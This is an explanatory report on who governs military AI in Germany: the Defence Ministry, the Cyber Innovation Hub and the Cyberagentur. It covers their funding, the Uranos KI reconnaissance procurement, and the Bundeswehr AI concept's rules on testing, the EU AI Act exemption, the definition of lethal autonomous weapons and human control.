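# Who leads military AI in Germany: the Defence Ministry, the Cyber Innovation Hub and the Cyberagentur

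## Who is in charge of AI in the German armed forces?

Three public bodies shape how the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces and their civilian administration, uses artificial intelligence (AI). The Federal Ministry of Defence (BMVg) directs the Bundeswehr and writes its rules on AI. The Cyber Innovation Hub, a digital innovation unit in Berlin, tests technology from start-ups with soldiers. The Cyberagentur (Agency for Innovation in Cybersecurity), a state-owned company in Halle, funds cybersecurity research that has a high risk of failure.

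The ministry's main rules on AI are in regulation K-9000/102, called the AI concept for short, which is valid from 9 April 2026. BMVg's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) is the public version. The ministry uses the definition in the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, which describes an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This definition can cover both office and battlefield software, and the ministry wants AI for both purposes.

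Public argument is mostly about weapons, and the ministry complains in the concept that people often wrongly equate AI in the Bundeswehr with autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Meaningful human control, a common demand in the UN debate, means that people keep real control over the use of force by weapons. The kill chain is the series of steps in an attack: find, fix, track, select, engage and assess a target.

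### What the three bodies are

The Defence Ministry, which is led by a cabinet minister, reorganised in 2025 because procurement had to become much faster (BMVg, 2025). It put armaments and innovation under a single state secretary, the most senior rank of official below the minister. It also planned a new innovation department, which would take over parts of the old planning department and of the department for cyber and information technology. The planners expected this to remove duplicated work and shorten procedures.

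As of 1 August 2026, the Defence Ministry's Innovation and Cyber department has three branches, according to the ministry's organisation chart (BMVg, 2026). One directs planning, one covers research, innovation and AI, and one covers cyber and IT capabilities. Unit IC II 6 handles AI, along with digitalisation and data governance.

The federal government founded the Cyberagentur in 2020. According to Cyberagentur (2025), it is an in-house company wholly owned by the federal government and led jointly by the defence and interior ministries. They share it because the founders wanted one body to look at internal and external security together. Its purpose is to run projects that may well fail but could change a field if they succeed. By August 2025 it had more than 100 employees.

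The Bundeswehr Cyber Innovation Hub's *About Us* calls the Hub the "change agent" of the armed forces and describes a team of soldiers, reservists and civilian employees who build links with start-ups. The Hub appears to be the older of the two innovation bodies, dating from about 2017. Its head calls it a Bundeswehr start-up, but this doesn't establish its legal status. The ministry's chart lists unit IC II 7 as managing the ministry's holdings in BWI (the Bundeswehr's state-owned IT company), the Hub and the Cyberagentur. That grouping suggests that the Hub is partly independent of the ministry, probably closer to a company than to a military office. Whatever its status, this unit in the Innovation and Cyber department oversees both the Hub and the Cyberagentur.

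The Hub had no office of its own for more than a year because building work had made its rented premises unusable. On 2 September 2026, CPM Defence Network reported in *Cyber Innovation Hub der Bundeswehr eröffnet neues Office in Berlin* that the Hub had moved into new rooms on Schöneberger Ufer.

At an event the ministry held in those rooms on 3 November 2026, alongside the government's Digital Summit, speakers explained how the Hub and the Cyberagentur divide the work. Michael Domberg of the Cyberagentur compared the supply of technology to a shelf from which the Hub takes things today. In the agency's *Digital-Gipfel* (2026), Domberg said its job is to make sure the shelf is still full in 15 years. Little of what the agency funds now is therefore likely to reach soldiers through the Hub soon.

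The ministry has also tried to bring the Hub and the Cyberagentur physically closer together. On 2 February 2026 Defence Minister Boris Pistorius and the Bavarian premier, Markus Söder, opened the Bundeswehr Innovation Centre at the former air base in Erding, Bavaria. Pistorius described it as a place where the Bundeswehr meets researchers, established companies and start-ups, and said that both bodies would have a presence there. The Cyberagentur said at the time that it was planning a liaison office in Erding to learn earlier which research questions matter to the forces. The centre does not change who owns either body or who signs off their work.

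### Who decides what in the ministry

Boris Pistorius was defence minister on 1 August 2026. The defence minister holds the power of command over the armed forces, and so has ultimate political responsibility for any AI system that the Bundeswehr fields.

Jens Plötner was the state secretary responsible for AI on the same date. Table.Media's *Ministry of Defense* (2025) reported in June 2025 that Pistorius had picked Plötner, a former foreign policy adviser to Chancellor Olaf Scholz, to replace the long-serving armaments state secretary Benedikt Zimmer that summer. BMVg's *The State Secretaries* describes Plötner's job as speeding up procurement and making the Bundeswehr better at innovation. The Armaments department and the Innovation and Cyber department both report to him, so if the officials who plan an AI system disagree with those who buy it, he can settle the matter without going to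 the minister. Nils Schmid, one of two parliamentary state secretaries, supports the minister on both departments' work.

Lieutenant General Michael Vetter, head of the Innovation and Cyber department, has the most direct control over AI policy. He was in post on 1 September 2026 and still held it at the November event. Vetter is an air force officer who joined the Bundeswehr in 1982 and rose through logistics and maintenance. AIDAQ's *Michael Vetter*, a conference speaker's profile, lists him as head of the ministry's department for cyber and information technology from April 2019 and of the newly created Innovation and Cyber department from October 2025. In both jobs he has also been the ministry's chief information officer (CIO), the official responsible for its information technology. BVL's *Generalleutnant Michael Vetter*, a profile from a logistics association, confirms that he has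 been both department head and CIO since October 2025.

Vetter approved the ministry's AI concept as head of Innovation and Cyber. Chapter 4.1 places the steering of AI within the overall responsibility of the departmental CIO, a post he also holds, so he heads the structure that carries out the rules he approved. Locker and Brink (2026) interviewed him that September for *Souveränität heißt nicht Autarkie*. They first asked about the document's purpose and pointed out that the revised version had taken years to appear.

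The concept provides for two chief AI officers under the CIO. The first handles strategy for the ministry, the forces and the civilian agencies. This officer follows the AI roadmap, looks for new uses of AI, advises projects that need a decision, and represents the German position in NATO, the EU and international bodies on cyber policy. The second covers only the Bundeswehr and coordinates the AI work of its branches and agencies. The ministry describes the duties of both posts but does not name anyone in either.

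The first officer also chairs a council of chief AI officers (the CAIO Council), and the second is a member. The council sets principles and guidelines for using AI, drafts strategies and regulations, and tracks AI activity across the ministry's area. It can also select AI questions for the two higher bodies that steer digitalisation as a whole. Each part of the organisation names a contact person who passes information up and down.

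On paper, much of this power is the power to write rules rather than give orders. The ministry insists in the same chapter that the new structure replaces no existing responsibilities and that the council is not a ministerial working group under the house rules. It describes the approach as central steering with decentralised implementation. Whoever owns a procedure, for instance in logistics or personnel, stays responsible for it and for the information it processes. A chief AI officer can advise that owner and coordinate the work, but the chapter gives the officer no right to overrule the owner. This avoids disputes over responsibilities, but it may also mean that nobody in the AI structure can stop a bad project alone, unless Vetter or Plötner uses the authority they already hold in the ministry.

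Some important decisions are made by project teams rather than the council. For example, the EU's AI Act exempts systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, and under the concept the project team generally makes the first decision on whether a system qualifies. It does so in the analysis phase, when it must tie the system to a purpose and document its choice. The ministry's lawyers warn in an annex that use by the ministry or the forces does not by itself qualify a system for the exemption. European courts have interpreted comparable exceptions narrowly, and in borderline cases the people who operate the system must give a sound justification.

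AI in weapons involves still more of the ministry. According to the chart, the Armaments department has a unit for unmanned aircraft, the forces' directorate has one for joint targeting (the selection of targets together with allies and across the services), and the Legal department has one for international law. A drone with AI on board could easily concern all three units, none of which is under Vetter.

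General Carsten Breuer, the Inspector General, was the highest-ranking soldier on 1 August 2026. Breuer advises the government on military matters and is responsible for the overall defence plan, which the ministry uses to determine what capabilities the forces should develop. The Inspector General therefore has a say in what the forces use AI for, but little say in how the ministry regulates it. The ministry has announced that Lieutenant General Freuding will succeed Breuer at the beginning of February 2027 (BMVg, *Generalleutnant Dr. Freuding wird neuer Generalinspekteur der Bundeswehr*).

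The Defence Ministry sets the rules for military AI, but the head of the forces' cyber branch can push AI projects within the branch and demand new ones. The branch, Cyber- und Informationsraum, was set up in 2017 and has around 12,000 soldiers and its headquarters in Bonn. It runs and protects the Bundeswehr's IT systems, conducts electronic warfare, fends off cyberattacks and counters disinformation. Under the AI concept, the second chief AI officer coordinates the AI work of several parts of the Bundeswehr, including this branch. Vice Admiral Thomas Daum led the branch in late November 2026. *Nach 8 Monaten* (Linnemann, 2026) reported that Major General Armin Fleischmann had become his deputy on 25 November, after the post had been empty for eight months. Fleischmann previously headed planning and digitalisation at the branch's headquarters, and as deputy he is also the Bundeswehr's chief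 security officer.

A second ministry, the Foreign Office, conducts Germany's foreign relations, including the talks on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in Geneva. The Defence Ministry has its own arms control unit, in its Policy department, but it agreed its official definition of lethal autonomous weapons with the Foreign Office, according to a footnote in the AI concept. That definition is much narrower than the everyday one given above.

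### The head of the Hub

Sven Weizenegger became head of the Cyber Innovation Hub on 15 June 2020 and still held the post on 3 November 2026. That is a long tenure for this field. Since he took over, the ministry has reorganised the department above the Hub, and the Cyberagentur has changed its commercial director.

Weizenegger came from business. The Hub's profile, *Head and CEO of the Cyber Innovation Hub of the Bundeswehr*, traces a career from "first official hacker" at Deutsche Telekom, Germany's largest telephone company, up to board level, where Weizenegger helped set up a new line of business. It also lists management jobs at start-ups. The profile is promotional, but the background fits the job, which consists largely of helping young companies and a large bureaucracy understand each other.

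The stated aim is to equip the Bundeswehr for national and alliance defence through "digital excellence and technological sovereignty". Sovereignty here means that Germany does not depend on others for key technology. Weizenegger also wants to change the Bundeswehr's culture. The Hub manages its own work with a method from the technology industry, in which the team sets goals and measurable results every quarter.

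In November 2026 Weizenegger was less upbeat than the profile, telling an audience that developing new technology is of no use if the organisation cannot absorb it. The complaint is telling from someone more than six years into the job, because the Hub can test a product with soldiers and recommend it, but the structures that would have to adopt it lie outside the Hub. The ministry tried to address the same problem by putting innovation and armaments under Plötner.

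Marcel Yon, an entrepreneur, appears to have led the Hub before Weizenegger, but the Hub's *About Us* page introduces only the current head. The reasons for that earlier change of leadership are unclear.

### The directors and the board of the Cyberagentur

Two directors run the Cyberagentur, one for research and one for business. Christian Hummert was research director in August 2025. He specialises in digital forensics, the recovery of evidence from computers and phones. Falling Walls' *Christian Hummert*, a profile for a science conference, lists six years of practical work for the police, a professorship at Mittweida University of Applied Sciences and time as head of digital forensics at ZITiS, the federal agency that develops technical tools for Germany's security authorities. His career has been closer to the interior ministry's side of the Cyberagentur's remit than to the military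 side.

Bettina Bubnys became commercial director of the Cyberagentur on 1 August 2025 and represented the company at the Erding opening six months later. She trained as an economist and held senior management posts at the Bertelsmann and Mercator foundations before becoming commercial director of MERICS, a Berlin institute for research on China. On taking office, she told the Cyberagentur that she wanted a consolidated research agenda to make Germany "more digitally sovereign". In Erding she told Pistorius that the company, which two ministries oversee, words its research questions so that several ministries can benefit and the Bundeswehr still gets something concrete.

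Bubnys succeeded Daniel Mayer, who was still in the post in February 2025. The company gave no reason for Mayer's departure when it announced his successor.

A supervisory board monitors whether the directors keep to the company's purpose, advises them, decides important financial matters and examines the annual accounts. It does not choose research topics, so it influences AI mainly through its financial decisions. Claudia Thamm became chair in early 2025, after the federal cabinet confirmed her nomination. Thamm, a lawyer by training, was then responsible for public-sector business at the Bundesdruckerei, the federal printing company. Her predecessor, Christian Mrugalla, had chaired the board since 2022 and left when his term ended at the end of 2024. Parliament has a direct view of the company's affairs through two members of the Bundestag, Wolfgang Hellmich and Jens Lehmann, who began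 second terms on the board in January 2025.

Christoph Igel appears to have been research director before Hummert, though the dates and the reasons for leaving are uncertain. On 15 August 2026 he became joint director, alongside Peter Martini, of Fraunhofer FKIE, a defence research institute for communication, information processing and ergonomics. The Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft's *Christoph Igel Joins Fraunhofer FKIE’s Institute Management* (2026) presents the shared leadership as a way to strengthen FKIE's position among the organisation's largest defence technology institutes.

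## What AI work do the Hub, the Cyberagentur and the ministry pay for?

Much of the spending is secret. In January 2026 the Defence Ministry, replying for the government, answered 58 questions from the Greens in parliament about the state's innovation bodies for security and defence. Deutscher Bundestag's *Forschungs- und Innovationsförderung der Bundesregierung bei Agenturen, Behörden, Hubs und Laboren* (2026), the public version of the reply, omits the budgets of the Hub and the Cyberagentur. Members of parliament received those answers in a separate document marked for official use only. The government said that budgets and project details together could show outsiders the forces' future capabilities. Project counts are public, as are some sums for the ministry's most prominent AI purchase, a surveillance system called Uranos KI.

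### How a need becomes a Hub project

According to the *FAQ* of the Bundeswehr's Cyber Innovation Hub, the Bundeswehr brings a need to the Hub, whose staff define the problem before looking for a product on the market. Soldiers and civilian employees can also send in their own ideas, though not all of these fit the team's priorities. Start-ups can get in touch too, but the Hub keeps no list of products it wants to place with the troops.

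The Hub runs a tender for each project and commissions the work; it gives no grants. Its staff test early prototypes with the unit that needs the product, the officials who would buy it, or both. To save time, the Hub focuses for a while on particular technology trends, holds hackathons and pitch days, and keeps in touch with venture capital investors to hear about useful start-ups early. Even if a test goes well, someone outside the Hub has to buy the product for the forces.

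The Hub has completed 101 projects since 2017 and dropped nine, the government told the Deutscher Bundestag. "Completed" means only that the Hub finished the project. The Greens asked only about completed and abandoned projects, so the government didn't have to give the more telling figure of how many of the 101 products soldiers use today. The government's examples of why projects ended early are mild: one turned out not to belong to cyber and IT, and another duplicated work elsewhere in the Bundeswehr. If more than nine in ten trials of start-up technology really succeed, the Hub is either choosing very well or testing fairly safe products.

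The count also covers all kinds of digital projects. The Hub's examples include a virtual-reality flight simulator for the air force, an app for soldiers who travel by rail in uniform, and online video consultations for a Bundeswehr hospital. It is unclear how many of the 101 involved AI.

Table.Media's *Bundeswehr Cyber Innovation Hub* (2026) reported in January that the ministry and parliament had increased the Hub's funds, and that the Hub was setting up units called "Spark Cells". In April the Hub started a scheme in Storkow, a garrison town in Brandenburg, where start-ups present new technology directly to soldiers. Table.Media's *CIHBw* (2026) linked the scheme to two aims, spreading the Hub's work beyond Berlin and searching the market more actively. The Spark Cells probably serve the first aim.

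At Storkow, soldiers may see a product before anyone has written down a need for it, which partly reverses the Hub's usual order. This could turn up products nobody would have thought to request, but it could also lead to trials of clever products that solve no pressing problem. The Hub's rule of starting with a need seems designed to prevent such trials.

### The Cyberagentur's research competitions

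The Cyberagentur's work is much further from use by the troops. It buys research through public tenders and gives no grants either. It mainly uses pre-commercial procurement, in which a public body pays several teams to work on the same problem before any product exists. The agency calls the whole contest a programme and each team's work a project.

A programme starts with a research question. The agency gives priority to needs it has worked out with future users and adds others from its own analysis of trends, according to Cyberagentur's *Presentation Brief introduction* (2026). Universities, research institutes, established companies and start-ups in Germany or other EU and NATO countries can win contracts. The chosen teams then work in parallel. Agency staff speak to them by video every month and meet them in person every three months. At fixed checkpoints, or "quality gates", the agency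 checks whether each team has reached its milestones. It can drop a team for missing them, or because a rival has more promising results or a more convincing method.

By January 2026 the agency had completed five projects and dropped 26. It has several teams compete on each question, so it is bound to drop many projects, and its record looks far worse than the Hub's. It is more surprising that an agency that exists to take large risks had not yet stopped a whole programme, which it would do only if the research topic itself no longer looked promising. This is partly because the agency dates from 2020 and its programmes last four to five years on average, so few can have run their full course.

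At the ministry's event in November 2026, Vetter told the Cyberagentur's guests that a research project that leads nowhere still succeeds, because the ministry has then checked whether the technology will matter. The government also says that results seem to improve when teams compete. That is plausible, but the government gave parliament no comparison with research by a single team.

The Cyberagentur says its research budget is about €80 million a year across all subjects, not only AI. By early 2026 it had awarded 14 programmes and had 114 employees.

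The Cyberagentur's strategy for 2026 to 2030 moves its research somewhat closer to use. The agency normally works at technology readiness levels 1 to 4, on a scale where 1 is a basic principle and 9 is a system proven in use. The strategy lets it go up to levels 5 and 6 where a programme requires it, so it can pay for tests under realistic conditions and check whether state bodies could use the result. The agency's *Strategy 2026-2030 sets a new benchmark* also commits it to its own test environment, so that it can judge a contractor's demonstrator independently, and to research questions with both civilian and military uses. It also makes passing results on to the state a binding part of the agency's job.

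A system at level 6 still needs much more development before a soldier can rely on it, and somebody else has to pay for that work. One possible source of money is the European Innovation Council, the EU's fund for risky new technology. The Cyberagentur has become an accredited partner of the council and says in *Europäische Innovationsfinanzierung* (2026) that this gives suitable projects a route towards the market.

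### AI in the Cyberagentur's programmes

AI is one of the Cyberagentur's "key technologies", alongside cryptology and quantum technology. It is also relevant to the agency's research on unmanned systems, predictive systems and how people work with machines. AI robustness is a focus of the new strategy. A robust AI system keeps working properly when it meets unusual data or when an attacker tries to mislead it, which is very important for software that has to recognise things on a battlefield.

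In NAFAS, part of the agency's programme on secure brain-computer interfaces, the company Zander Laboratories is developing devices that detect a person's mental state without surgery. A machine could then adapt to its user, for instance by showing less information to someone who is overloaded. The agency requires the data to be secure and the person to keep control over it. It presented NAFAS at the November 2026 event as one of four programmes with first milestones, but its account describes aims and requirements rather than test results.

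The mobile quantum computer programme had produced more results, though it is not AI research. The company neQxt demonstrated a first working stage of its machine in August and later displayed a model in public for the first time. Two partnerships, Oxford Ionics with Infineon and Quantum Brilliance with Parity Quantum Computing, pursued different designs in parallel, which is the kind of competition the agency wants.

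The agency also finds topics through open ideas competitions. The first, HAL2025, asked for ideas on autonomous intelligent systems in swarms, and the entries led to a research programme. The second, HAL2027, was open until 18 August 2026 and offered €150,000 in prizes for ideas on a secure office workplace in public administration. Cyberagentur's *HAL2027 Makes Government Administration Safer* (2026) lists secure work with AI, trustworthy assistants and protection against manipulation among the relevant problems. Such work might benefit a police department or a tax office as much as the Bundeswehr.

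The agency has a commission that advises its staff on ethical questions. Staff can use a "red button" system to demand an opinion on a subject that seems ethically very troubling. The agency also regularly asks in its tenders for ethical studies that run alongside the technical research.

### Uranos KI

The ministry's own large AI purchases are much closer to combat. Uranos KI (KI is German for AI) is a reconnaissance network for watching large areas on NATO's eastern flank. Parliament approved the purchase in December 2025. Panzerbrigade 45, the German brigade in Lithuania, will use it first, and other brigades will follow.

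Uranos KI gathers data from drones in the air and unmanned equipment on the ground. In *Keynote Parlamentarischer Abend*, a speech to a parliamentary evening in April 2026, Lieutenant General Heico Hübner, deputy head of the army, said the sensors detect optical, seismic and acoustic signals and come with a radio network. They might therefore detect a vehicle behind trees by its noise or by vibrations in the ground. The software combines the reports into one picture of the battlefield in close to real time. According to *German army preparing to introduce dozens of AI systems from 2027*, the purpose is to shorten the time between detecting a target, telling the commanders and possibly using a weapon. Uranos KI mainly covers the find, fix and track stages of the kill chain.

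Two teams are building competing versions. Airbus works with the drone maker Quantum Systems. Helsing, a Munich defence AI start-up, works with ARX Robotics, whose small unmanned ground vehicles can scout, carry ammunition and recover wounded soldiers, according to heise online's *AI*. Fitzmaurice (2025) reported in *Germany approves procurement projects, plans AI reconnaissance system* that both teams are to combine components already on the market and that the Bundeswehr is buying eight complete systems from them.

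The sums are less certain. *Germany Contracts Airbus, Helsing for AI-Powered Surveillance System*, an article from the small news outlet osna.fm, put the Airbus contract at about €55.8 million and Helsing's at about €80.4 million for four systems each, or roughly €14 million and €20 million per system. Together the contracts come to about €136 million. The newspaper Handelsblatt has estimated the whole project at about €170 million, and the difference may come from options for further purchases. Even the lower total is more than the Cyberagentur's entire research budget for a year and a half.

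The Bundeswehr plans to test both versions side by side for several years and then choose one for series production. This is sensible if it wants to avoid depending on a single supplier. Osna.fm reports that unnamed critics object that two parallel systems cost too much and could take money from other projects. They have a point about the price, but choosing one supplier before soldiers had used either product could easily have cost more.

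The timetable has slipped. Before the contracts, heise online's *Surveillance AI for the Bundeswehr* reported that the winning system should reach the brigade as early as 2026. In December 2025 the Bundeswehr expected a first capability between 2026 and 2028. By September 2026 the plan was to give a first version to two combat battalions by mid-2027, while the competition continues.

There is little public evidence of how well Uranos KI works. The Bundeswehr has demonstrated it with air and ground reconnaissance equipment, and it produced a common picture of the battlefield. But a demonstration is a weak test, and a commander would want to know how many real targets the software misses, how often it raises a false alarm, and what happens when an enemy jams the radio links.

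More detail is available on a different system for the same brigade. It links reconnaissance drones to loitering munitions, which circle over an area until an operator assigns them a target. The Bundeswehr tested it in the Altmark region in December 2025 and in harder scenarios at Ohrdruf the following spring. The system hit fixed and moving targets, and SPARTANAT's *Test of an AI-powered drone network* (2026) reported that the project was on schedule for 2027. The system's central component is a command program that the Bundeswehr developed itself. Hübner lists that program separately from Uranos KI, so the good results at Ohrdruf are not evidence that Uranos KI works.

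Euronews' *Bundeswehr testet Kamikaze-Drohnen und KI-Zielsoftware in Litauen* (23 November 2026) reported tests of attack drones and AI targeting software in Lithuania. It is unclear whether Uranos KI took part.

### AI for headquarters and intelligence

Uranos KI serves the battalions. In September 2026 the Bundeswehr was evaluating 30 AI tools for higher levels of command, all meant to speed up decisions on the battlefield. Vice Admiral Daum, head of the cyber branch, hoped for a prototype in the second quarter of 2027 and full use in 2028. Most of the tools come from German companies, according to The Straits Times' *German military evaluating 30 AI tools for introduction from 2027* (2026).

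The best-known product of this type, the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir, is not an option for now. In April 2026, Daum ruled out buying it, when many in Europe were worried about depending on the United States and about who controls the data. Hübner said the same month that the army's corps and divisions have experience with NATO's version of Maven from exercises. German staffs may therefore have to use one system in NATO headquarters and another in their own, and the two will need to exchange data.

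The ministry is also buying AI for intelligence work. hartpunkt's *Internet Reconnaissance* (2026) reported in November that the Bundeswehr wanted to spend about €50 million on a tool that collects, analyses and displays freely available information from the internet. The Bundeswehr is buying the tool through BWI, its IT company.

These are a few of many projects. The Bundeswehr's internal database of AI projects has more than 400 entries, from logistics to battlefield management. An entry may be a finished product or only an idea, so the total doesn't show how many are in use.

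### Is the Bundeswehr too slow?

The sharpest criticism comes from Zowislo-Grünewald, Beitzinger and colleagues (2026), some of whom are close to the armed forces. Their paper for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, *Mehr KI für Verteidigung und Resilienz*, describes a "valley of death" between concept and implementation, where projects spend years. They say the administration hardly uses AI despite being short of staff. They blame a low tolerance for mistakes, overcautious leaders and a rigid habit of putting precaution first. On the battlefield they see scattered data, slow decisions and poor detection of small drones.

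Three of the paper's four authors work at the Bundeswehr's university in Munich, and it grew out of an October 2025 workshop with 53 participants from Germany and Estonia, so it reflects a good deal of inside knowledge. But it does not measure the delays or follow any single project through the system. This makes it better evidence of what experts find frustrating than of where the Bundeswehr loses time and how much.

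The paper calls for simpler tenders, contracts awarded directly to companies for short development partnerships, and secure AI models for office work. It also calls for a military counterpart to SPRIND, the federal agency that funds breakthrough innovations for civilian and dual use. Two months earlier, the government had answered "no" when asked in parliament whether it planned a version of SPRIND for defence.

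The ministry is relying on the Bundeswehr Innovation Centre in Erding instead. The centre is a department of the Bundeswehr's procurement office, and its staff are supposed to prepare the purchase of a product while soldiers are still trying it out. If this works, it will remove the "valley of death", the wait between a successful trial and the start of a separate procurement process. The ministry formally set up the centre on 1 December 2025 and wanted it to take on all its tasks by the end of 2026. In January the centre had not completed any projects, and the government said it was too early to judge its work.

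The government was more confident about the existing bodies, calling the Hub proven and successful and the Cyberagentur indispensable to Germany's long-term security. It could cite an external evaluation of SPRIND that ran from August 2023 to December 2024, but it gave only its own opinion and the project counts for the Hub and the Cyberagentur. Neither shows whether the forces adopt AI quickly enough.

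Some of the people responsible accept much of the criticism. Weizenegger has made a similar complaint, that new technology is useless to an organisation that cannot absorb it. Hübner said that the army tends to want gold-plated solutions and must now put ideas into practice quickly. He also said that unsatisfactory progress on D-LBO, the army's digital radio and networking programme, was hurting the readiness of its units. The programme has little to do with AI, but Hübner called it essential for moving data between land forces. Until it works, even a good AI-generated picture of the battlefield may not reach everyone who needs it.

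## How much human control do the Bundeswehr's own rules require?

Under the Bundeswehr's AI concept, people must decide whether to use military force and must set the limits within which an AI weapon operates, but they don't have to approve each target. The ministry names the checks a weapon has to pass but sets almost no thresholds for passing them.

### The status of the concept

The AI concept is an internal regulation approved by a department head, so it does not have the force of a law passed by parliament. It covers trials as well as regular use. The ministry had an earlier AI concept, apparently from 2019, but the new text does not mention it or list what has changed.

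The ministry produced the public version largely from a classified one. According to *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026), the federal government's reply to questions from the AfD, the full concept has 46 pages plus annexes. The public version has 36 pages before the annexes. The government also told parliament that the concept follows an AI roadmap, which the public version mentions but does not include. The classified pages may contain firmer or looser rules on weapons.

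BMVg also tells its staff to interpret the rules in a way that makes responsible use of AI possible and does not substantially restrict or delay it. A project manager who is unsure what a passage means therefore has a reason to proceed with the project.

### What the EU exemption removes

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by risk. It bans some, sets strict requirements for high-risk systems and much lighter ones for the rest. The requirements include disclosing information, keeping documentation and, in some cases, assessing the effect on fundamental rights. They apply mainly to manufacturers and suppliers, and partly to operators. Neither the bans nor the requirements apply to exempt weapons.

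The ministry wants the exemption mainly because disclosure could reveal military secrets. It also says that documentation and transparency duties could slow the build-up of new capabilities. It tells project teams to always check whether the exemption applies.

The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, and a weapon's status is rarely in doubt. The ministry's lawyers also count exercises and preparations for an operation as military purposes, though claiming that the forces might one day use a system militarily is not enough. Systems with several uses are harder to classify. The Act would apply to a reconnaissance drone's software when the Bundeswehr used it for flood relief, but not to civilian software that the Bundeswehr used only for fighting.

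An exempt weapon must still comply with international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), the German constitution and data protection law. The EU's lawmakers considered international law the better framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The ministry has also borrowed some ideas from the Act, such as a conformity check before a system goes into service, but it largely decides for itself how strict that check is for an exempt weapon.

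### From risk assessment to approval

Every AI system is supposed to go through risk management from the first analysis until the Bundeswehr retires it. The people responsible weigh the benefits against dangers such as malfunctions, attacks on the system and breaches of the law. They then reduce the dangers or, as a last resort, prohibit the system's use. They must also consider the risk of doing without AI, such as being weaker than an enemy who has it. This is reasonable, because a slow defence can also lead to deaths, but supporters of any weapon can always make the same argument.

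An annex groups the risks under data, models, users, operations and regulation. Several are serious in a weapon. An enemy can manipulate what the sensors pick up, the software can get worse as conditions change, and soldiers can come to trust it too much. The annex also lists the possibility that a system changes its goals without anyone noticing. It describes each risk in a sentence or two, without indicating how severe the risk must be before the ministry stops a project.

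Much of this process did not exist when the concept took effect, and the ministry still had to write a separate regulation on AI risk management and a checklist for regular audits. It expects to have too few resources to manage every risk equally, so it plans to rank the risks with NATO tools. Office software and systems for the forces go through basically the same process.

The rules on testing are more concrete. Specialists who were not directly involved in developing a system must test whether it works under conditions they set in advance, using data the developers kept out of training. They check its accuracy, how it handles altered inputs and what it does when something fails. They must repeat the tests after any retraining.

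Further tests follow with previously unused data. High-risk systems must pass "zero-failure tests", in which the software may not make a single mistake. Quality tests measure overall performance, for example with the F1 score, which falls when a system misses real targets or raises false alarms.

The ministry does not specify which cases a zero-failure test for a weapon should include. The testers of an attack drone might include ambulances and school buses, but a test with only a few clear pictures would be easy to pass. It is also unclear who would class a weapon as high-risk, because the AI Act's categories do not apply to systems exempt from the Act.

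After the tests, the system must pass a conformity check, which covers laws, regulations, ethical norms and NATO's principles for AI. It must then be approved for use before it may go into service. The Bundeswehr must repeat the conformity check after any substantial change.

Weapons also need a legal review. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to examine whether international law would forbid a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The ministry orders this review, which is separate from the conformity check. The concept covers the review in only a few lines.

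The ministry wants to retrain AI models and update them during missions, and to adapt weapons particularly often. A retrained model may recognise targets differently from the one the lawyers examined. The technical checks start again after retraining, but the public version contains no rule on when the lawyers must review the weapon again.

### The German definition of a lethal autonomous weapon

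In April 2026 the German government told parliament that it opposes fully autonomous weapons beyond human control and wants an international ban on them. It treats weapons that have autonomous functions but remain under human control as a separate class, and wants rules for them.

The ministry's definition, in footnote 11 of the concept, is very narrow. A lethal autonomous weapon is meant chiefly to use lethal force against persons alone. Without any human influence or control, it perceives its surroundings and its own internal state, assesses the situation, decides, acts rationally, evaluates the result and learns from it. A weapon has to meet all of these conditions to count. Two examples show how easily one can fail to:

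| Condition | Drone that finds and attacks vehicles | Ship's missile defence |
|---|---|---|
| Meant chiefly for lethal force against persons alone | No, its targets are vehicles, even if the crews die | No, its main targets are missiles |
| Acts without any human influence or control | Arguable: someone launches it and chooses the area | No, if the crew supervises it and can stop it |
| Learns from the result | No, if its software stays the same in flight | No, if its software stays the same in use |

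The drone falls outside the definition even if it selects every vehicle itself and nobody can call it back. A drone that targets infantry would meet the first condition, but it would still fall outside the definition if its software did not learn from its attacks. The condition about human influence leaves unclear whether choosing a search area counts as influence. If it does, hardly any weapon would meet the definition, since few commanders would want one they could not influence at all.

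Most other definitions are wider. *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a paper by the Bundestag's research staff, notes that no legally binding definition exists. According to the paper, the term is usually understood in its everyday sense, as a weapon that can attack without anyone having to steer it or confirm each attack. The anti-vehicle drone easily fits this definition. The ship's defence could fit it too, at least when it fires at boats with people on board.

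The ministry's complaint that the public confuses military AI with lethal autonomous weapons is therefore only partly fair. Some military AI, such as software that sorts spare parts, is not a weapon. But critics who use the ordinary definition of lethal autonomous weapons may be talking about weapons that the ministry's own rules allow.

### Control without interaction

Since so few weapons meet the definition, the rules on human control matter much more in practice. Germany and France promote the same list of rules in Geneva, and Chapter 3.3.5 sets out what they think people must do when they use weapons with autonomous AI functions. People need proper training. They must understand how the weapon works and how its surroundings affect it, and be able to monitor its reliability. They must set the rules for its use and precisely define each mission's goal, types of target, duration and area.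 They must also remain responsible for the decision to use the weapon and for any breach of humanitarian law, and keep the weapon within a human chain of command.

Nearly all of this happens before the weapon is launched. The mission frame is probably the most useful item, because it limits what the weapon can do on its own. A commander can much more easily answer for a drone that may attack only tanks in one valley for 20 minutes than for one that may attack any vehicle in a whole district for a day. Yet the ministry sets no maximum duration or area, so both missions could satisfy the list.

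The ministry's list leaves out the power to stop an attack, while the Deutscher Bundestag paper includes effective ways to intervene among its criteria for meaningful human control. The omission is strange, even though the ministry presents its list as incomplete and the requirement may exist elsewhere, perhaps in the classified version.

In the most disputed sentence, in chapter 2.3, the ministry writes that human control is not the same as human interaction. It wants people to take part in selecting and attacking targets whenever possible but does not require this for every use of a weapon. How much involvement is needed depends on the situation. Less may be enough in air combat or at sea, far from civilians and civilian infrastructure, than in a city.

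Humanitarian law gives a good reason for this difference. It obliges armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, keep attacks proportionate and take precautions beforehand. An object flying fast towards a warship over open water is very probably a missile, so the crew can make most of these judgements in advance. In a city, a family's car may stop beside a tank after the drone has taken off, and somebody then has to judge whether the attack is still lawful. The parliamentary researchers write that autonomous weapons have a limited ability to make complex legal judgements of this kind. They add that supporters of the weapons cite greater precision, greater speed and fewer human errors.

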